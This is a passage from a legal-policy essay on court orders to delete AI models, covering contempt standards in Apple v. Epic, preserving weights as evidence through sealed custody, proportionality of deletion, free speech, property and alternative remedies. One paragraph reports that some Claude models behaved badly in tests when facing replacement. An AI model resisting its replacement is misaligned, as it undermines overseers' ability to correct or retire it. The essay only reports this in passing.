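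Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the injunction did not mention commissions, and that fairness requires explicit notice of what an order forbids. The appeals court had answered that such a requirement would let companies keep inventing loopholes while plaintiffs kept returning to court. In its view, a judge may consider the "spirit" of an injunction when a company uses a dubiously literal reading to evade the injunction's goals. The court also compared the commission to a state tax so high that it destroys what the state has no power to ban.

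The Supreme Court took the case on June 30, 2026. The question in U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) is whether violating an order's spirit is enough for civil contempt, or whether the order must clearly and unambiguously forbid "the precise conduct at issue". Epic Games (2026) had already argued that the case did not really present this question. That is reasonable, because the appeals court also read "prohibiting" to include severely hindering and found that two of Apple's restrictions on links violated the injunction's exact terms. The justices could decide the case on such narrow grounds.

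In November, Epic told the court that Apple's standard would create "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*. Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia and companies including Spotify and Microsoft support Epic (Levytam (2026), *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). The case is still undecided in early December 2026, and argument is set for January 11, 2027 (U.S. Supreme Court (2026)).

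Suppose the order against Pellworth covered only "the chatbot's weights and all copies", and Pellworth trained a student model on the chatbot's answers the day before deleting the chatbot. The appeals court's approach would allow the judge to hold Pellworth in contempt for evading the order. Under Apple's approach, Pellworth could answer that the student is not a copy and that the order did not prohibit distilling the chatbot.

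A judge can avoid this problem without waiting for the Supreme Court. The order could expressly forbid distilling, merging, transferring or fine-tuning the chatbot from the day the judge signs the order, and require Pellworth to ask before doing anything similar. That would satisfy Apple's standard for every method listed. If Pellworth used an unlisted method, the result could still depend on the Supreme Court's decision.

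### Keeping evidence while deleting the model

A US company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. If it destroys electronic evidence to keep the other side from using it, a judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company, or even enter judgment against it. Ruth needs Pellworth's weights as evidence that the chatbot memorized her diary, and the bank may need them for a claim against Pellworth. Deletion would also make an appeal pointless, since a higher court that reversed the order couldn't restore the model. A judge should normally postpone permanent erasure until the appeal is over and order Pellworth to stop using the model in the meantime.

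The New York Times's case against OpenAI shows how preserving evidence can conflict with privacy. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The newspaper wanted them as possible evidence of copying, while OpenAI objected that keeping them would break its promises to users. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

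Lawmakers have given this conflict little attention. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and policies and found none that fully explains what to preserve after a stop, although the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organizations to check their duties to retain records before erasing anything. For Pellworth, that means giving the judge a list of related cases and notifying the other parties before it destroys a key.

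Sealed custody can reconcile the two duties. Pellworth would encrypt one copy of the weights, with its checkpoints and training records, under a new key and send it to a neutral custodian. It would then erase its own copies and destroy the old keys. The new key is necessary because cryptographic erasure is unreliable if someone else has a copy of the old keys.

The court can divide the new key so that no single person can open the archive. In a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The court's expert, the forum's expert and Pellworth's expert each receive a different point on the line. One expert alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Any two experts can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, so they could still open the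 archive if the third lost their point or refused to cooperate.

The experts would examine the model on a computer with no internet connection, much as lawyers inspect secret source code in patent cases. A neutral party should run that computer so that the developer can't erase the experts' work. In 2024 OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the search data that the New York Times's team had stored on a machine OpenAI provided.

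Custody also has drawbacks. The archive is a complete copy of a model that a court ordered destroyed, and a thief who stole it would need only two shares of the key to open it. Patients who objected to Pellworth keeping their messages may also object to a custodian keeping them. For a very dangerous model, the judge might keep only the training records and the results of tests that both sides' experts ran before deletion. In other cases, the order should set a date to review the archive, and the custodian should destroy it when the last related case ends.

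## Whether courts should hold the power to delete models

A judge who orders a company to delete a model may destroy something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and an appeals court cannot restore it. Supporters think courts need a remedy this severe because companies would otherwise profit from breaking the law. Most critics accept that judges should be able to order the deletion of some models but think the usual wording of these orders covers far too many.

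### The argument for deletion

The argument has five premises:

1. A company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law.
2. A model trained on unlawfully obtained data holds part of that gain.
3. Companies can treat a fine as a business cost.
4. Some harms continue for as long as the model exists.
5. No milder order would both take away the gain and stop the harm.

Few people dispute the first premise. Utsunomiya and colleagues defend the second by arguing that the developer keeps two advantages even after deleting the files. It saved the money it would have spent on licenses or on making its own data, and it reached the market sooner.

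They compare such a developer to a thief who returns stolen property. Returning it may reduce the punishment but does not undo the theft. This is a good argument for holding the developer liable but a weak one for deleting its model, because returning the property does affect the punishment.

Whether a company can treat a fine as a cost depends on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company would gain $20 million from copying some data, has a 30% chance of getting caught, and would then pay a $5 million fine. The expected fine is only $1.5 million, so copying is profitable. If the company also had to give up the $20 million when caught, its expected loss would be $7.5 million, and copying would still be profitable. To make copying unprofitable, the company would have to lose more than about $67 million when caught ($20 million divided by 0.3).

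Wilf-Townsend accepts that a fine could be that large, but sees no reason to expect existing damages to come close. Privacy cases are especially difficult because courts often refuse to put a dollar value on the loss. A judge can order deletion without setting that value. A plaintiff who can't prove a past financial loss may also find it easier to get into court by asking for an end to a continuing harm.

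The fourth premise is the best reason to prefer deletion to a monetary remedy. A model can keep revealing memorized data and can be used to infer things about people who were never in its training data. Once Pellworth has paid a fine for the copying, it has no financial reason to stop running a profitable model.

The fifth premise is the weakest. A ban would stop Pellworth from using the chatbot, and court-ordered retraining would remove the messages from it. Anyone who wants the weights destroyed has to explain why those orders would fail in the particular case.

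### When the penalty is out of proportion to the wrong

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because it requires deleting the whole model if any of its training data was unlawful. He calculates that Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of its training data. If using those works had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would require OpenAI to delete GPT-4.

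He does not accuse the FTC of doing anything like this, and he thinks deletion reasonably approximated what Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had gained.

Traditional disgorgement takes only the profit that came from the wrong, a limit that model deletion lacks. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), the Supreme Court approved an award of one fifth of the profits from a film in which a studio had copied parts of a play, since the stars and the studio's own work had earned much of the rest. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite this case in support of taking a developer's gains, but it is at least as useful to a developer that wants to keep most of them.

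However, a source's share of training tokens is a poor measure of its value. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's performance depends disproportionately on a small amount of high-quality data, such as professional journalism and edited books. Wilf-Townsend also recognizes that quality matters. His Shakespeare figure shows how little of a model's training data one source may supply, but a judge would still need evidence of how much that source contributed to the model's performance.

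Two hypothetical companies, Brackwell and Tolland, each copy 80,000 photos of skin conditions from a medical charity without permission. Brackwell uses them to train a skin-cancer detector, while Tolland adds them to the training data for a general-purpose assistant.

| | Brackwell | Tolland |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the model | $3 million | $4 billion |
| Gain from the photos | $2.7 million | $2 million |
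| Cost of deletion to the company | $3 million | $500 million |
| Cost of deletion for each dollar gained | $1.11 | $250 |

Tolland would lose less than its model's full value because it could train a replacement without the photos. Training the replacement would cost $200 million, and Tolland would lose another $300 million in profits while customers waited. Brackwell could not build its detector without the photos.

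Economists commonly argue that a penalty should exceed the gain because many violators escape. If one in ten gets caught, the penalty should be about ten times the gain, or $27 million for Brackwell and $20 million for Tolland. Deletion would therefore be 25 times too harsh for Tolland and, by itself, only a ninth as harsh as it should be for Brackwell. A $500 million penalty would make sense only if Tolland had a 0.4% chance of getting caught.

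The threat of deletion would also give the charity great leverage. Tolland would rationally pay almost $500 million to keep its model, even though the photos were worth only $2 million to it. Even a 2% chance of winning a deletion order would be worth about $10 million to a plaintiff, so people would bring weak claims in the hope of a settlement. Wilf-Townsend thinks a public agency might show restraint, but private plaintiffs have little reason to.

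Some supporters see this severity as an advantage, because ordinary penalties have done little to restrain the largest technology companies. But if a company could lose its main product over one bad document among billions, taking more care would hardly reduce that risk. The company might not build the model, even if it would have done far more good than harm.

### Wilf-Townsend's test

Under Wilf-Townsend's proposal, a judge would first roughly estimate the model's value and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would usually be appropriate, and Brackwell would lose its detector.

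If the data contributed little, the judge would normally keep the model but would first consider three other things:

- **Culpability.** Tolland might have bought the photos from a supplier that promised they were lawful, or it might have ignored repeated warnings. Deliberate or repeated lawbreaking can justify a harsher remedy.
- **Hardship.** The judge would compare what deletion would cost Tolland with the harm the charity and its patients would suffer if the model survived, and would also consider the public.
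- **Alternatives.** A filter, further training or a compulsory license might do enough.

He borrows from cases about buildings that accidentally extend onto a neighbor's land. Courts often make the building's owner pay for the strip of land instead of removing the building, provided that the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about the intrusion. But because the builder broke the law, courts order removal when the hardships to the two sides are similar. If Tolland's assistant kept revealing identifiable patients' photos and nothing else could stop it, the judge could order deletion even though the photos had contributed little to the assistant's value.

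In her Jotwell review, Kaminski objects that estimating the data's contribution could bring back the valuation problems that made deletion attractive. This is a fair criticism, but it matters less in extreme cases. It's clear without a precise figure that Brackwell depends on the photos and Tolland doesn't. Valuation is harder for a model like the bank's, where one company's general model and another company's specialized data both matter.

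Wilf-Townsend also notes that a private plaintiff who wins a deletion order can sell its right to enforce it. If Brackwell's detector is worth more to Brackwell than its destruction is to the charity, the charity can accept payment to let Brackwell keep it. The FTC can't easily do the same, because it would be taking money to let a violation continue, and it doesn't know how strongly the victims object. He therefore advises public agencies to take extra care before destroying something useful.

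### Who bears the loss

Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) objects that even a well-proportioned order may harm the wrong company, because many businesses contribute to an AI system. Suppose a data broker stole the charity's photos and sold them to Tolland, which then sold its assistant to hundreds of hospitals. Deleting the assistant would hurt Tolland and the hospitals, but the broker would keep its fee.

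Lee also argues that a remedy meant to put Tolland where it would have been without the violation should leave it with a working model, because Tolland would have built nearly the same assistant without the photos.

Lee wants courts and regulators to ask whether a remedy fits the harm and how it would affect everyone in the supply chain. She thinks they would also need more remedies to choose from. For a model that causes harm in use, she uses the escalating steps of a product recall as a guide. According to Kaminski's review, she still allows for deletion when the offense is egregious or the potential harm is great.

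These are sensible questions, but a company should not escape a deletion order just because innocent customers depend on its model. Otherwise a developer could protect an unlawful model by selling it quickly to as many hospitals as possible. A judge could give the hospitals time to switch to another product and make Tolland pay their costs.

Kaminski thinks both articles neglect the FTC's reasons for using deletion. The agency used it more often after the *AMG* decision, and its commissioners may have been developing it to replace the financial remedy they had lost. If so, Congress could reduce the need for deletion by giving the FTC better financial penalties, though it would still have to deal with models that keep causing harm.

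### Do judges know enough?

Few judges could say what a set of photos contributed to a model or whether a filter works. Perez adds that an agency can build expertise by supervising a company over time, while a court that issues a single deletion order may have neither the expertise nor the access.

But judges often decide technical cases, and they can appoint neutral experts. When the US government settled its antitrust case against Microsoft in the early 2000s, the judgment set up a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code. A similar panel could test Tolland's assistant. Agencies also make technical mistakes. The Commerce Department gave no technical findings when it forced Fable off the market.

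Judges who lack expertise may even lean toward deletion, because a filter needs years of testing and adjustment. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that deletion will sometimes be preferable simply because it is easier to administer. That is a reasonable tiebreaker when the model is cheap, but a court should pay for an expert before deleting an expensive model for that reason.

### What users lose

The people who rely on a model usually had no part in the violation. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. Some had built their work around the older model, and others were emotionally attached to it. These users had a newer model available, so a deletion order that left no replacement could be much worse.

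But companies discontinue products all the time, and customers rarely have a right to keep them. Users can also be victims, as the patients would be if Pellworth's chatbot repeated their messages to strangers. Users' dependence on a model is a good reason to give them notice, a transition period and help moving their data. It justifies keeping the model only when they would lose something important that no other product provides, such as a diagnostic tool for a rare disease.

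### Does free speech protect a model?

A company could argue that a deletion order violates the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to restrict speech. Elon Musk's xAI is making a related argument against a Minnesota law on AI "nudification". The law forbids website operators and software developers to let users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image of an intimate body part that the photo did not show (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

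Penalties under Minnesota's nudification law can reach $500,000 per violation. According to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*, xAI calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 nudified images would owe $50 billion. xAI also argues that the law could cover harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. Minnesota replies that it has a strong interest in stopping sexual images of children and other people who never agreed to them.

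xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's enactment. A company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, he reasoned in a passage quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. As Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports, xAI had already changed its Grok product in the state by then.

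On October 2 an appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it gives little indication of whether the judges accept xAI's argument. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects that the appeal may settle what an AI company must have known or intended before a state can hold it liable. If the judges require some degree of fault, a plaintiff would find it harder to get a model deleted merely because users had found a way to misuse it.

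In older cases, courts considered whether computer code is speech. In the 1990s the US government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get an export license before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001 a third agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas it expressed.

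Weights have a weaker claim to being speech than source code does, because people don't write them and can't learn ideas by reading them. A chatbot's answers have a stronger claim, since they are words that people want to read. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that its chatbot's output was speech. The case later settled without resolving the question.

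The reason for an order may matter more than what the order destroys. If a judge orders a model deleted because the company stole its training data, the order is easier to defend, since it doesn't depend on the model's output. Ordering a chatbot deleted because of its answers is riskier. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges permanently shut down a newspaper for publishing scandalous articles. A developer could cite *Near* to argue that destroying a chatbot over some unlawful answers also suppresses millions of lawful ones. An order that barred only the unlawful answers would be much safer.

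### Property and due process

Developers can also argue that weights are their property. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Secret weights would probably qualify. But owners have no general right to payment when the government stops them from harming others. In 1928 the Court let Virginia order landowners to cut down ornamental cedars that carried a disease dangerous to nearby apple orchards. The state did not have to pay for the trees' value.

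Due process is a better objection. Before Tolland permanently loses its model, it should have notice and a real chance to contest the evidence, including the estimate of what the photos contributed. A hospital with its own copy should have the same chance.

The Constitution also limits how severe a punishment can be. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages will rarely be lawful if they are ten or more times the compensation. Tolland could cite that ruling, since deletion would cost it 250 times what it gained. The comparison is imperfect because the ruling measured money damages against the plaintiff's loss, not the defendant's gain, and because a judge may order deletion to prevent future harm. But if a ban would prevent that harm equally well, Tolland could reasonably argue that the additional loss from deletion is punishment.

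### Destroying something nobody can restore

In their study of the generative-AI supply chain, Lee and colleagues argue that destroying an infringing model adds little to a permanent injunction except that it cannot be undone. A company that keeps its model under an injunction can use it again if the law changes or the copyright owners grant a license. Deletion wastes the computing that went into the model and destroys evidence that other plaintiffs may need.

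Deletion also deprives researchers of old models, which they use to study how a dangerous behavior developed or to check results published years earlier. Jeremy Straub argued in Lawfare in 2023 that deletion punishes society by throwing away potential scientific advances, and proposed releasing the wrongfully obtained data to the public instead. That might work for data whose only owner was a competitor, but in Pellworth's case it would mean publishing the patients' messages, which is the harm the patients went to court to stop.

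Some developers have their own reasons for keeping old models. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research, users who value particular models, and safety. Some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and the commitment might make future models less likely to resist replacement.

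Anthropic's moral reason for preserving models is that they might have experiences or preferences that matter, though it does not claim to know that they do. If they do, permanent deletion might wrong the model, while storing it costs very little. Many philosophers and scientists doubt that current models have any experiences, and a stored model is not running, so it is unclear what preservation does for it. The argument is best understood as a case for precaution. It would justify storing a model instead of deleting it when both options protect the victims equally well, but it is too uncertain to outweigh a clear harm to a person.

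A company's promise to preserve a model can't override a court order, and Anthropic's promise has an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete. The exception is necessary because any developer could otherwise protect an unlawful model by promising never to destroy it.

Deletion is sometimes useful because it is irreversible. Thieves can steal a stored model, and new managers can put it back into use. These risks justify deletion when even one use could be disastrous, or when the company has shown that it will ignore a ban.

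### Alternatives between a fine and deletion

A judge who finds a fine too weak and deletion too harsh has several other options:

| Option | What the company loses | Can the court reverse it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited ban | Its head start and the profits from that period | Yes, though not the lost time | Users lose the service, and the company may use the model in secret |
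| Royalty | A share of future revenue | Yes | The model keeps causing any harm that money can't repair |
| Sealed custody | All use of the model | Yes | Someone may steal or misuse the stored copy |
| Deletion only after repeated violations | Nothing at first, then the model | Not after deletion | It comes too late for a dangerous model |

A time-limited ban can work like the head-start injunction that Mukherjee and Chang propose. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite a 1990 trade secrets case in which a court approved such an injunction. If the photos saved Tolland two weeks of work, a two-week ban would be proportionate, whereas Brackwell might face a ban lasting years. The ban also has to stop the company from using the model to train its replacement, or the company will have a better product when the ban ends.

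Royalties work best when the plaintiff would have sold a license anyway. In a 2007 case about Toyota's hybrid cars, a federal appeals court accepted that a judge can let a patent infringer keep selling its product in return for a continuing royalty. Wilf-Townsend suggests a fee each time a model produces something too close to a protected work. The judge could set the fee above the plaintiff's loss to give the developer a reason to prevent copying, without telling it how. But someone would have to decide whether a text that is 80% identical counts, and then detect every such text among billions of answers. A royalty is also a poor remedy for the patients, who never wanted to sell their messages.

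Courts can use sealed custody as a remedy as well as to preserve evidence. It has the same effect as deletion for customers and competitors, but an appeals court can still return the model. It is usually better than deletion while an important legal question remains open. The company should pay for the storage.

Reserving deletion for repeat offenders fits Wilf-Townsend's emphasis on culpability. He describes how Amazon found several times over several years that Alexa had not deleted location data when customers asked, and each time failed to fix the problem. The FTC's 2023 order barred Amazon from building or improving its products with data it was required to delete, but let it keep its existing models. Under a rule for repeat offenders, those models would have been plausible candidates for deletion.

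Such a rule needs an exception for models that are dangerous in themselves, such as one fine-tuned to produce sexual images of children. It would also have to apply to the people who run a company, because they could otherwise start a new company after each violation. For most other models, a judge could combine the options. The judge could let Tolland keep its assistant running but order it to pay the charity several times the price of a license and leave the photos out of its next model. If Tolland used the photos again, the judge could put the assistant in custody, and order its deletion if Tolland then ran a hidden copy.
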